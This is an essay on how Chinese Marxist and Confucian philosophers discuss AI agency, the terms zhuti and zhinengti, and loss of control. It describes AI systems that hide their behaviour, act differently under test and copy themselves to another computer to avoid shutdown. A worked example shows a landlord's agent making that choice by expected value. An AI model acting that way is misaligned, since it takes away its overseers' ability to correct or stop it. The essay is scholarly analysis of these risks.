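# Marxist and Confucian Philosophy of Technology in Chinese Scholarship on AI Agency

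## Loss of control, and the Chinese words for agency

Chinese philosophers disagree about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Many hold that it is a tool. Some think it could become a subject in its own right, and others, mostly scholars of Confucian thought, ask what place a machine could take in human relationships. Hou 侯 (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey written in Japanese, dates the growth of this literature from July 2017, when China's State Council published a national AI plan that listed ethical norms among the supports for developing the technology. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, found that China's main academic database indexed 151 articles on AI ethics in the first half of 2025.

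Much of this writing takes its vocabulary from either Marxism or Confucianism. Marxism, the doctrine of the ruling Communist Party, includes a theory of people and the machines they make. Confucianism describes how people become good through their relations with one another. Both predate AI, so it is an open question how far each can accommodate the worry that humans could one day be unable to direct, correct or stop an AI system, which researchers call loss of control (*shikong*, 失控).

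### The loss-of-control argument

The argument usually runs as follows.

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan, use tools and act for long stretches with little supervision.
2. Such a system may pursue a goal that nobody intended. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and a wrong goal can produce the same behaviour. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
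3. People may fail to notice. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in the test.
4. People may notice and still fail to correct the system. Most goals are harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system has a reason to avoid one, for example by concealing what it does or by copying itself to another computer.
5. The harm may be irreversible, because the people who would have repaired it no longer have the means.

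Experts disagree about nearly all of this, including how to define loss of control. Some think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible. The argument that people could lose control of AI requires only that a system behave as if it had a goal and protected it, so proving that machines lack consciousness, feelings or free will would not be enough to answer it.

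In the sudden version of loss of control, a system resists correction and takes control quickly, perhaps after a jump in ability or a period of deception. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that doesn't require a hostile system. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, these systems no longer depend on human workers, and strikes no longer hurt anyone. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, so people hand over one decision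 after another, each for a sensible reason.

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible because losses in one area make it harder to prevent losses in another. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing people can use that money to influence both law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less say over the economy, while in the worse one AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

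*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. This matters because the argument depends on people losing their bargaining power, which they would keep if progress stalled while firms still needed human staff. The gradual version is still hard to dismiss on philosophical grounds, because every AI system in it could do exactly what its designers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

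### Agent, subject and quasi-subject

In English, an agent is roughly something that acts. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan ahead and act for reasons. On this account, systems can differ in how much agency they have and in what kind. Chinese writers use several words to cover the same range of meaning.

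| Chinese term | Literal sense | Use in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| *zhinengti* 智能体 | intelligent entity | AI agent: a system that perceives, decides and acts towards a goal |
| *daili* 代理 | proxy, representative | AI agent, seen as acting on someone's behalf |
| *nengdongxing* 能动性 | active power | agency as the power to start and steer action |
| *zhuti* 主体 | subject | the one who knows, acts and bears responsibility, as opposed to the object acted on |
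| *zhutixing* 主体性 | being a subject | subjectivity: the standing and capacities of a subject |
| *ni zhuti* 拟主体, *zhun zhuti* 准主体 | imitation subject, near-subject | quasi-subject: something that functions in part like a subject without full moral standing |

DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) sorts the common names for AI agents in the engineering sense into those built on *daili*, which suggest a representative, and those built on *zhinengti*, which suggest an entity with some independence. Usage has been loose. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, used both in one 2024 report and sometimes added the English word "agent" for clarity. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)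 reports that they define agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. The Chinese text, which Sinocism reproduces in part, uses *zhinengti* for the agent and defines it as a *xitong* (系统), "system", without calling it a subject.

Other translators use *zhuti* (主体), "subject", for "agent". Jiqizhixin's *智能代理*, an encyclopedia entry on a Chinese AI site, gives *zhineng zhuti*, "intelligent subject", as an alternative translation of "intelligent agent". In ethics, Hou 侯 notes that some Chinese authors translate "moral agent" as *daode xingweizhe* (道德行为者), someone who performs moral acts, while others use *daode zhuti* (道德主体), "moral subject".

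Going back into English, the translator has to choose again. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* is an article whose title asks whether an AI agent can become a moral subject. Its abstract contains this sentence: 道德主体性根植于人类特有的感性对象化活动. Here are two defensible translations:

- Moral *subjectivity* has its roots in the sensuous, objectifying activity peculiar to humans.
- Moral *agency* has its roots in the sensuous, objectifying activity peculiar to humans.

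The journal's own English abstract uses "moral subjectivity". To most English readers, that suggests private experience, or perhaps bias, so the sentence seems to be about what it is like to be human. Translating the term as "moral agency" makes the sentence a claim about who can choose between values and answer for the choice. This fits better with the rest of the abstract, which discusses those capacities.

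But "agency" is not a perfect translation either, because *zhutixing* also carries a sense of being in charge. Su 苏 and Qi 齐 (2026), in *人工智能时代思想政治教育主体性问题探究*, treat it as a position that can be taken over when they warn that machines may usurp the *zhutixing* of teachers and students who have come to depend on them. Xiao (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Issue of Cognitive Subject*, similarly wants a division of labour in which people can always "reserve the subject status for themselves". Even a culture can have *zhutixing*, though nobody takes this to mean that cultures are conscious. Guo, in *An Analysis of the Connotation of Cultural Subjectivity*, quotes Xi Jinping as saying, in an unofficial translation, that a culture "must possess its own subjectivity" if it is to stand firm.

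*Zhutixing* also has a political history. Lin's *Subjectivity* describes a turn towards subjectivity in Chinese thought after Mao, partly in reaction to his ultraleftism and partly in response to Western ideas. The turn began with the philosopher Li Zehou's 1979 book on Kant and developed within Marxist philosophy, so a Marxist who now defends human *zhutixing* against machines is using a term with some prestige.

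All this makes a sentence like "AI has no *zhutixing*" hard to interpret. The author may mean that AI is not conscious, that it cannot bear responsibility, or that it should not be in charge. All of these could be true of a system that resists shutdown.

Some writers do distinguish agency from subjectivity. Wei (2024) argues in *Agency and Intentionality for Artificial Agents* that an agent can be a person, an animal or a physical system, whereas a subject must be conscious. In Wei's view, an AI system has goals and therefore a kind of "as if" intention, but it does not know who it is, so its autonomy "is agency, not subjectivity". The paper is three pages long and offers no test for this self-knowledge, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine might have it. The distinction is still useful because a philosopher who accepts it can worry about what a machine will do without first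 granting it any moral standing.

The quasi-subject is a compromise between agent and subject. According to Hou 侯, Duan Weiwen proposed the label for AI in 2017, arguing that AI only imitates the functions of a subject, without self-consciousness or free will. Duan's purpose was partly practical, as he wanted to separate the responsibility of those who control a system from that of those who design it.

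*Nengdongxing*, the other Chinese word that might be translated as "agency", appears in discussions of people handing something over to AI. *论人机混合认知系统中人工智能的认知地位*, an article on thinking that humans and machines do together, concludes that AI has no independent authority and owes its place in the partnership to the *nengdongxing* that humans cede to it. The author takes this to show that humans keep their authority. Someone worried about gradual loss of control would be less reassured, because that loss happens through this kind of ceding.

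### Marx's concepts: a factory machine

Marx's term *practice* covers the material and social activity by which people change the world and themselves. Weavers, for example, turn yarn into cloth and in doing so acquire skills, habits and a place in a workforce. The power loom in a nineteenth-century mill is also a product of practice, because engineers studied weavers' hand movements and built them into iron. Marx called this embodiment of human powers in a made thing *objectification*. There is nothing wrong with objectification, and a chair is as much an example of it as a loom.

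*Alienation* begins when people's own products and powers come to dominate them. The mill owner sets the speed of a loom built on weavers' knowledge, and the weaver has to keep up or leave. Wang 王 (2026), in *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, summarises Marx's view that the machine system is society's "general intellect" in material form, and that its use raised production while also giving capital an instrument for exploiting workers. Marx's remedy was to change who owns the machines and what they are used for, since destroying them would lose the gain in production.

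Applied to AI, the distinction counts against the idea that a machine's intelligence is its own. *审思与扬弃* (2026) treats AI as an objectified product of human powers, and warns that its apparent intelligence has created many illusions. On this view, the apparent ability of a chatbot, like that of the loom, is other people's knowledge in a new form.

Gradual loss of control is easy to restate in these terms. People make something, come to depend on it, and find that it runs their lives, though no machine has rebelled. Marxists would also recognise the point about strikes, but they would disagree about who ends up with the power, because a Marxist will look for the owner behind the machine. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing debate concerns power passing to a small group of people, but they argue that a great deal of it could pass to the AI systems themselves. The comparison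 with the loom doesn't help explain that possibility, or sudden loss of control, because a loom pursues no goals when its owner is away.

### Confucian concepts: a parent and a child

In Confucian thought, people become humane only in relation to others, and only through a long process of learning. For example, a father teaches his small son to greet his grandmother before sitting down to eat. The greeting is part of *li* (礼), ritual propriety, which covers the conduct people owe one another, from table manners to mourning. By practising it, the boy is supposed to develop *ren* (仁), humaneness. Di Toro points out that the character 仁 combines "person" with "two".

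Father and son are also roles, and each role comes with duties. The son owes his father love and respect, and the father must love, raise and educate his son. The relationship is unequal, as are the other basic Confucian relationships that Di Toro lists (ruler and official, husband and wife, older and younger brother, friends), but both sides have duties. Ritual is also more than drill. According to Jia (2020), in *Li Zehou’s Reconception of the Classical Confucian Concepts of Autonomy and Individuality*, Li, the philosopher who began the turn to subjectivity, read Confucius as transforming outward ritual into a person's own intention and drive. For example, the boy greets his grandmother at first because his father insists, and later because he wants to.

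This is relational ethics, which grounds duties and standing in relationships and roles. It lets people ask what a care robot should do for an old man, and how he should treat it, without first settling whether the robot is conscious. But humaneness involves feeling, and Di Toro doubts that designers can give empathy to something that feels nothing. She also notes that present-day authors prefer to leave filial piety, the son's virtue, out of AI ethics because it is closely tied to family and human emotion.

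Parents expect to lose control of their children, and if the upbringing went well they are glad of it. A Confucian would worry more about a grown son who recognised no duties to anyone than about one his parents could no longer control. In Confucian terms, then, the danger in the loss-of-control argument is a powerful system that people cannot command and that observes no duties.

### Journals, institutes and official policy

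Much of the debate takes place in a broad field known in China as "dialectics of nature". The name comes from *Dialectics of Nature*, the title Soviet editors gave the unfinished manuscripts on science and philosophy by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, when they published them in 1925. Journal of Dialectics of Nature's *About the Journal* gives the journal's subject as the philosophy, history, sociology and cultural study of science and technology. The journal first appeared in 1979, after a personal instruction from Deng Xiaoping, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences supervises it. Tang 唐 (2025), in *Chinese Studies in the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology*, describes an English-language selection from the journal's first seven years, with papers on cosmology, Chinese medicine, mathematics and the *Book of Changes*, and the social functions of science and democracy.

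Other authors, including Wang, Xiao, Su and Qi, work in schools of Marxism, the university departments that teach China's compulsory political courses and also do research. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which is separate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the state's main research institution for the humanities and social sciences. Its Institute of Philosophy publishes *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究) and *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态), and both have carried articles on AI ethics.

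Publication in such a journal shows that the editors found the argument acceptable and that the author could make it in the vocabulary of the field. State funding, which Wei and Su 苏 and Qi 齐 both acknowledge, shows that a funding body thought the topic worth studying. Neither is evidence that any official agrees with the conclusion, so it would be a mistake to read the article as a statement of what the Chinese government thinks.

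Chinese scholars disagree too much for their papers to serve as evidence of policy. Xiao wants only humans to have the status of subject. A 2026 article in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* recommends balancing humans and AI as two subjects, to protect against "reverse value alignment", in which AI reshapes human values. Opinions on loss of control vary just as widely in Hou 侯's survey. Chen Xiaoping, who chairs the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, thought AI could not rule humanity in the short term, but considered this a long-term risk that people must face. Du Yanyong proposed limiting how intelligent AI products may become. Wang Tian'en, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considered AI a possible threat to human existence as a whole. Hou chose notable papers and did not attempt a count, so the survey shows the range of opinion but not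 how common each view is. Evidence about policy has to come from documents that state bodies issue, such as the May 2026 guidelines.

### Four questions

With positions this far apart, it helps to ask every author the same things.

1. What is AI? It may be a tool, a subject, a quasi-subject or the holder of a role. The Chinese word matters here, because *zhinengti* commits an author to much less than *zhuti*.
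2. What could be lost? Some authors fear losing the ability to stop a machine. Others have in mind work, moral judgement, or the human position as subject.
3. Who is responsible? Candidates include users, designers, owners, the state and, for a few authors, the machine.
4. What remedy follows? If the trouble lies with owners, better training of the model will not cure it, and if it lies in the model's goals, neither will a change of owner.

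Kulveit and colleagues, for example, treat AI as a cheaper and often better substitute for human work and judgement. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In their account, responsibility is spread across many decision-makers, because those who resist the pressure to replace people are displaced by others who do not. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have and finding ways to protect it, but they admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

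## Marxist arguments that an AI agent cannot be a moral subject

*人工智能体能否成为道德主体?*, published in 2026 in the social science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, uses Marx's concept of practice to argue that an AI agent cannot become a moral subject. The argument therefore does not depend on a theory of consciousness. The paper also warns about what would happen if people treated AI as a moral subject.

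### The practice argument

In the article's abstract, the reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. People change the world through material production, and they change themselves in the process.
2. In this way they develop the capacities of a moral subject: forming intentions, choosing between values and taking responsibility in society.
3. An AI system is human knowledge in the form of an instrument. Algorithms and data constrain what it does, so it has no purposes of its own.
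4. It also stands outside the relations of production, meaning who owns what, who works for whom and who gets the product. It therefore cannot have the moral feelings and responsibilities that people developed over history by living in such relations.
5. So an AI system is not a moral subject.
6. Treating it as one would create a new form of alienation. People would hand over their moral judgement and their own subjectivity would wither, while talk of the machine's responsibility would hide who really holds power.

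The history of human labour alone does not show that an AI agent cannot be a moral subject. Even if humans acquired moral capacities through work, something else might acquire them in another way, just as engineers built aeroplanes without repeating the millions of years it took wings to evolve. A Marxist can reply that responsibility, unlike flight, is partly a relation to other people. When a nurse gives the wrong dose, her hospital can dismiss her, the patient can sue her, and she may lie awake over it. An AI system that recommends the same dose cannot lose wages or have to face colleagues.

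The claim that AI stands outside the relations of production presumably means that AI takes part in them only as property. Companies own AI systems, rent them out and use them to replace staff, but the systems, like a loom in a factory, can't negotiate wages or join a strike.

The argument that AI agents cannot be moral subjects because algorithms and data determine their behaviour is weaker. Causes also determine what human brains do, and Engels, following Hegel, described freedom as insight into necessity. A Marxist therefore can't disqualify machines on the grounds of determinism alone, and has to argue that they have no purposes of their own.

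Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, reach the same conclusion from the history of the concepts of subject and person. They complain that participants in the debate over legal personhood for AI have mostly weighed functions against technical realities without asking what makes anyone a subject. Their argument, like the practice argument, leaves moral and legal responsibility with humans.

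The warning about a new alienation could apply to a hospital that lets an AI system decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed. Ten years later, few of its doctors have ever made such a decision themselves. When a family complains, the managers blame the algorithm, although they bought the system and chose how much weight it gives to a patient's age. This danger is plausible, but it can arise without anyone calling the system a moral subject, because the staff only have to stop checking its decisions. Denying AI that status therefore won't prevent this kind of alienation.

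The article's abstract ends with the question of how people can master the powers they have created, which it treats as the ultimate question of technological civilisation. It does not claim that AI is easy to control. Other Marxists go further and conclude that a machine cannot rule anyone because it cannot be a subject.

### Marx on machines

Marx wrote in *Capital* that even the worst architect is ahead of the best bee, because the architect builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. Yuan 袁 (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, uses this comparison to argue that AI cannot engage in practice. People plan, invent and know what they are doing, whereas an AI system only executes instructions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, didn't know that it was playing Go. Yuan ranks machines below even animals, because machines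 do not feel hunger or thirst.

Yuan supports the point about awareness with a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back the right characters. The people outside think he is fluent, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers.

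Some of Yuan's case is now out of date. He wrote before ChatGPT and held that AI could not really learn or invent anything new. Wang Yaqi, who reads AI through Marx's account of the machine system, describes a fibrosis drug that has reached phase 2 clinical trials, for which one AI system found the biological target and another generated the molecule. Searle's Chinese room argument has held up better, but it gives no reason to worry less about control, because the man in the room gives good answers without understanding them and could give dangerous ones with a different rulebook.

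Nearly all these authors cite a passage from the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. Marx wrote that nature builds no machines and that machines are products of human industry. In the English version quoted in Lan's *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, they are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". Yuan accordingly calls AI "machine 2.0", a machine that replaces some mental labour as well as physical labour.

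But Marx also described machines as if they were alive. In the same notebooks, he describes the machine as a skilled craftsman with a soul of its own in the mechanical laws that work through it, while the worker steps to the side of the production process. In *Capital*, the automatic machine confronts the worker as "dead labour" (past work stored in a thing), which dominates and sucks up "living labour" (the work that someone is doing now). Marx did not think that machines had intentions. He blamed the conflict on the capitalist use of machinery, and Wang Yaqi adds that capital gave the machine its soul.

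Yuan explains the risk from AI through historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces what it needs to live shapes its politics, law and ideas. On this theory, the benefits and dangers of AI come from how people use it, and the mode of production determines that use. Under capitalism, Yuan expects mass unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, the sale of private data, and a rich elite that upgrades its own bodies and genes. He also accepts that humanity could be destroyed, because rival capitalist states may put AI into weapons and go to war.

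He thinks the risks that remain under socialism would be small, controllable and no threat to human survival. His example is people using AI against one another in personal conflicts. He does not describe a socialist country that has contained a serious AI risk, and his conclusion follows only if all the serious risks come from the pursuit of profit.

### Liu Fangxi's social brain

Liu Fangxi 刘方喜 (2025), of the Institute of Literature of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives a more developed account of what AI is in *自动社会机械大脑* ("automatic social mechanical brain"). Liu compares three tools that people use to produce intelligence.

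| | Individual brain | Writing and other symbols | AI computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it biological? | yes | no | no |
| Does it belong to one person? | yes | no | no |
| Does it produce intelligence automatically? | yes | no | yes |

A library contains far more than any one person knows, but it can't write a book, as a large model trained on its contents can. Nobody mistakes the library for an alien mind, because it does nothing on its own. According to Liu, people make this mistake about AI because it works by itself, as a head does. They correctly notice that its intelligence is not that of an individual, but then conclude that it is not human. This is wrong because the model's intelligence comes from society, which is also human.

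Marx noted that people in the eighteenth century still called crafts "mysteries", because only experienced insiders understood them. With steam-powered machines, engineers then used physics to replace the craftsman's private knowledge with public science. Liu argues that AI does the same to the knowledge of people who work with words and numbers.

Unlike Yuan, Liu accepts that machines have intelligence. Liu regards a computer's ability to turn a disorderly mass of information into an ordered product as better proof of this than the Turing test, which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human. A Marxist can therefore acknowledge what AI can do and still deny that it is a new species.

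The political part of Liu's argument starts with the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Marx said workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from its capitalist use. Liu calls this the difference between an "ontological problem", about machines and humans as such, and a "sociological problem", about who owns the machines. A farmer doesn't feel ruled by a hoe, but an assembly-line worker does feel ruled by the machine. The threat to the worker is real, and it comes from the few people who control the machine through big capital.

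Liu thinks that fear of superintelligence repeats the Luddites' mistake and adds a religious element. Engels described religion as a fantastic reflection of the forces that control people's daily lives, first natural forces and later social ones. Liu thinks the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly presents a social power as a supernatural one when he writes of a new species that will replace *Homo sapiens*. In Liu's view, this story distracts people from a coming conflict between humans, which Liu expects especially once white-collar workers lose their jobs.

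This argument has some merit. A company that says its product may soon outgrow human control is also saying that the product is very powerful, and its customers and investors may like that. But AI could be a social power in exactly Liu's sense and still be beyond its owners' control, because the source of a power does not determine whether anyone can control it. A bank run consists entirely of human decisions, yet no depositor, banker or minister may be able to stop it. Marx and Engels made the general point themselves in *The German Ideology*. Lan quotes their description of how our own product becomes "an objective power above us, eluding our control, thwarting our expectations", and applies it to technology.

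### Wu and Li on living labour

Some Marxists do not class AI wholly as dead labour. The distinction between living and dead labour matters a great deal in Marx's economics, because he held that only living labour creates new value. A machine passes on the value it already has. A loom that costs £1,000 and wears out after 10,000 yards of cloth passes on ten pence to each yard. Any value beyond that and the cost of the yarn and other materials comes from the weavers.

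Wu and Li (2025), in *From “Technological Empowerment” to “Human-Machine Integration”*, argue that large AI models show intentionality (being directed at something, as a belief or a plan is), autonomy and a capacity for valorization (making value grow). On their account, the models are merging with knowledge workers, combining human agency with the machine's passivity and the creation of value with its transfer. They conclude that Marx's theory of the living labour subject needs further development.

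Xiao Feng 肖峰 (2024), in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究*, develops a similar idea more fully. A large model stores the past work of programmers, data labellers and the many people whose writing was used to train it. Its parameters are fixed after training, so in that respect it is dead labour, like a loom. But it can respond flexibly to what a user wants, and some models also suggest the next question. The resulting text depends on both the user's prompt and the model, and their contributions are hard to separate. Xiao Feng thinks one could already speak of a "hybrid subject", and that a more autonomous model could count as a new kind of subject doing living labour.

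Scholars who see AI as a tool argue that it does not create value by itself. Wen (2025), in *From Large Industry to Large Models*, says that a large model is a tool capital uses to reorganise digital work, not an autonomous subject or an independent creator of value. In Wen's account, the value it seems to produce by itself comes from past and present human labour. *Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production?* (2024) argues that generative AI makes useful things without creating value in Marx's sense. *Knowledge-Based Labor Force* (2024) classes AI as new means of production, not new labour power.

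On intentionality, they could answer that a map is about a city only because people draw and read it that way, and that a model's sentences are about the world for the same reason. They could also point out that intentionality can come in degrees. For instance, *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents* (Tian, 2025) compares the intentionality of machines with that of bats. As for autonomy, a model works unsupervised because somebody decided to leave it that way. Xiao Feng supplies another reply, perhaps unintentionally, by saying that an unused model is a "dead thing" whose supposed self-evolution happens only while people use it.

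These replies are a fairly good defence of Marx's theory of value, but they have little bearing on whether people can control AI. For Marx, value is a social relation between people who exchange the products of their labour, so an ox that pulls a plough creates none. A model could likewise do all the work in an office without creating any value in this sense, and the office might still be unable to stop it. Getting its purposes from people does not make a machine safer either. A heat-seeking missile has only the purpose that its designers gave it, but it will keep following an aircraft even if the crew who fired it change their minds.

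### An agent with a badly specified goal

Yuan argues that people who fear AI will rule humanity are assuming that AI is human, and more capable than existing humans. In Yuan's view, AI is not human because it cannot engage in practice, so it cannot surpass or rule humanity, let alone destroy it.

Lan reaches a similar conclusion but concedes much more to machines, accepting that AI may one day have humanlike cognitive and reasoning abilities. Lan still considers AI simulated intelligence that has no life experience and cannot truly understand "existence" or "needs". Lan believes humanity is "fully capable of leading the process of technical development", though doing so will require laws, ethical standards and better prediction of risks.

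Both authors treat the question of whether AI is a moral subject as if it settled whether people can control it. Control doesn't depend on moral status, since prisoners are moral subjects under other people's control and a forest fire can be out of control without being a subject. A better test of the authors' reasoning is a system that, unlike a fire, changes its plans when people try to control it.

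Suppose a landlord with several thousand flats assigns an AI agent to keep the number of open repair complaints low. The agent has no feelings and no awareness that it exists. It forecasts how many complaints will be open in 30 days under each plan it generates, and carries out the plan with the lowest number. It soon finds that it can close complaints without sending a plumber. The tenants protest, and the landlord's engineers decide to switch the agent off on Friday.

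Tenants file 20 complaints a day. If the agent does nothing, it is switched off on Friday, nobody closes the new complaints, and 600 of them are open after 30 days. Its other plan is to copy itself to a rented server and keep working from there, using passwords it already has. It estimates a 90% chance that this will work, leaving no complaints open, and a 10% chance that the engineers will catch it at once, leaving 600 open.

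- Accept the shutdown: 600 open complaints.
- Copy itself: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 600 = 60 open complaints.

So it copies itself. It has not rebelled, and it does not want to live. It has compared two numbers.

The practice argument could be entirely right that this agent is not a moral subject. The agent takes no part in material production as a subject, it has no class interests or moral feelings, and nobody would put it on trial. The landlord is responsible for what happens. Yuan would say that the agent is only executing instructions, and he would be right, but the trouble started because it executed an instruction that mentioned complaints when the landlord wanted repairs.

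A Marxist has a better reply, which is that the agent depends on human work. It needs electricity, hardware and people to maintain them. Xiao Feng quotes a remark that ChatGPT would become just a line of code without the digital workers who monitor and maintain it. This dependence gives the workers a material source of control, as a Marxist would expect. But they can use it only if they know what they are maintaining. A technician at a data centre keeps servers running for thousands of customers and doesn't know that one of those customers is a runaway program. The workers' control also weakens if other machines take over the maintenance.

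The agent's chance of success depends on its abilities and on the landlord's computer security. Engineers can study both, but the concept of practice doesn't help assess either, so "AI cannot escape control" does not follow from "AI is not a subject." The example also doesn't show that such escapes are likely, because the 90% figure is invented.

### Why gradual loss is easier to accept

Marxists who dismiss fears of a runaway machine are often alarmed by a more gradual loss of human subjectivity. In *On the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Subjectivity*, Yang and Li (2024) call AI a means to an end, yet they think it is aggravating alienation. They say AI violates people's dignity, weakens their autonomy and independence, displaces them as subjects in society, and distorts their dealings with one another.

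They also say that AI faces the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is difficult and expensive. This is a loss-of-control argument, but it doesn't require the machine to be intelligent.

Yang and Li want people to keep to the principle that humans are the subjects of practice, to unite technical rationality with human values, and to maintain a clear boundary between the human subject and the AI tool. The boundary seems ill-suited to some of the effects they describe, because a commuter who can't find her way without a navigation app has lost some independence even though she has always thought of the app as a tool.

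Deng (2025) argues in *数字文明主体性的理论审视* that once investors use a technology to increase their capital, it traps human development in a structure built around data, and people and things change places as subject and object. *The Crisis of Human Subjectivity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Its Resolution* (2025) warns that people are becoming appendages of an intelligent social system, which recalls Marx's description of the worker as an appendage of the machine.

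The concept of alienation accounts for this slow loss without attributing a will to the machine, because the machine's owner supplies the will, as with the power loom. Sudden loss seems to require a machine with a will of its own, which these scholars think only practice can produce. Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, therefore calls the singularity and the end of humanity "counterfactual" risks. In Wang's view, AI will instead end wage labour and the capitalist class that lives on it.

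Wang Yaqi, writing as a Marxist, takes sudden loss of control more seriously. She says that people today worry less about unemployment than about AI escaping human control and turning on them, and she attributes this anxiety to the opaque way AI systems gain knowledge. She cites warnings from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Her remedies include turning value alignment (making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and intentions) into engineering standards that people can verify, and building legal and ethical requirements into development from the start.

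Yet even she describes the greatest threat as a machine that acquires self-awareness while carrying out orders, which would exclude the landlord's agent. She does not get this worry from Marx, who she says judged machinery mainly in terms of economics and class. She still thinks the answer must include changing who benefits from the technology, and she considers talk of silicon life replacing carbon life exaggerated.

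Most Marxist accounts of gradual loss of control still leave the owners of capital in charge. They make little use of Marx's argument in *Capital* that the capitalist is a personification of capital, whom competition forces to keep expanding. A factory owner who refused to buy the faster loom went out of business. If competition forces a firm to hand its decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the owner may keep the profits for a while but have little say in what the firm does. A Marxist could accept this without believing that any machine is conscious.

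### Who owns the system

Asking who owns an AI system brings in facts that an analysis of the model alone would miss. Someone decides how long to test the system, how many people will supervise it and which passwords it gets. That person's employer may lose money for every hour the system is off, in which case an engineer who wants to shut it down needs permission from someone with a reason to refuse.

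In another 2025 article, *对象化数智劳动*, Wen regards the data behind large models as humanity's accumulated digital labour, and sees a contradiction between the models' public role as infrastructure and the private monopoly over them. If a whole society supplied the data and now depends on the models, it is hard to see why a few shareholders alone should decide how much risk to take.

One response is to share the technology. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, see open-source communities as a form of resistance to capital's monopoly on intellect, but doubt that these communities can fundamentally break capital's hold on technology. Even if sharing weakens the monopoly, it may make loss of control harder to stop, because anyone can run a published model and its developers can't recall the copies if it turns out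 to be dangerous.

Yuan says that China's socialist system has fundamentally resolved the major risks of applying AI. Lan makes a similar case in more detail, citing public ownership as the mainstay of the economy, state supervision that keeps capital from overriding social interests, and the official "people-centred" approach. These institutions might well help with unemployment or the sale of private data. But private companies develop many of China's leading models, so Marx's questions about capital apply in China too. How well the state can supervise these companies also depends largely on how well its supervisors understand the systems.

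Governments also have reasons to hurry. Lan describes AI as the object of a new round of international competition, and a state that fears falling behind may cut short a safety test as a company would. Pressure from rivals remains even under public ownership, which removes shareholders' profit as a motive.

In the landlord's case, asking about ownership would reveal who chose the number of complaints as the target, who saved money by employing fewer plumbers, and who let the agent keep its passwords. A court or a tenants' union could use those answers. If the city took over the flats, it might rehire the plumbers. But if it kept the same agent, target and passwords, the agent would still compare 60 with 600.

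## Proposals to treat AI as a second subject beside humans

Some Chinese philosophers share the Marxists' fear that human subjectivity will wither, but would grant AI the standing of a subject, which the practice argument denies it. Sun and Wang (2026) argue in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* that people have begun to take their values from AI and should respond by accepting it as a second subject. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, who work in the School of Humanities at Southeast University in Nanjing, published the article in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* in May 2026.

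### Three errors in value alignment

Developers usually treat alignment as a one-way process, in which they choose the values and train the model until it follows them. Sun and Wang fault this approach for human-centredness, instrumentalism and too much faith in technical control.

They trace human-centredness to Protagoras, who called man the measure of all things, and accept that it was reasonable in earlier technological ages. But they think that now that AI systems learn and make decisions, human-centredness tempts developers to imagine they can fully implant human values and keep complete control. They call this tendency "value colonisation", in which the side with the better technology exports its values and hides the unequal relationship behind them.

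An AI model carries values from its designers and training data before anyone uses it, so instrumentalism doesn't suit it as well as it suits a hammer, which has no moral quality until somebody uses it. Developers who think the model is neutral add a second set of values to those it already has. For example, if a company trained a recruitment model on 20 years of its own decisions, during which managers preferred men, and then instructed it to be fair, the model would still contain the old preference.

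On technical control, Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to give a machine values. Developers can write the values down as rules or have the machine infer them from what people do. Sun and Wang think rules are too crude, and cite the time Google's Gemini refused to produce images of white people even when users explicitly asked for them. Inference has a different limit, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model's output to a given goal and cannot produce a new understanding of what is valuable. They also see a contradiction in believing that people control a model while admitting that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. The two are not quite contradictory, since riders control horses without seeing inside their heads, but riders rely on centuries of experience with horses that nobody has with a new model.

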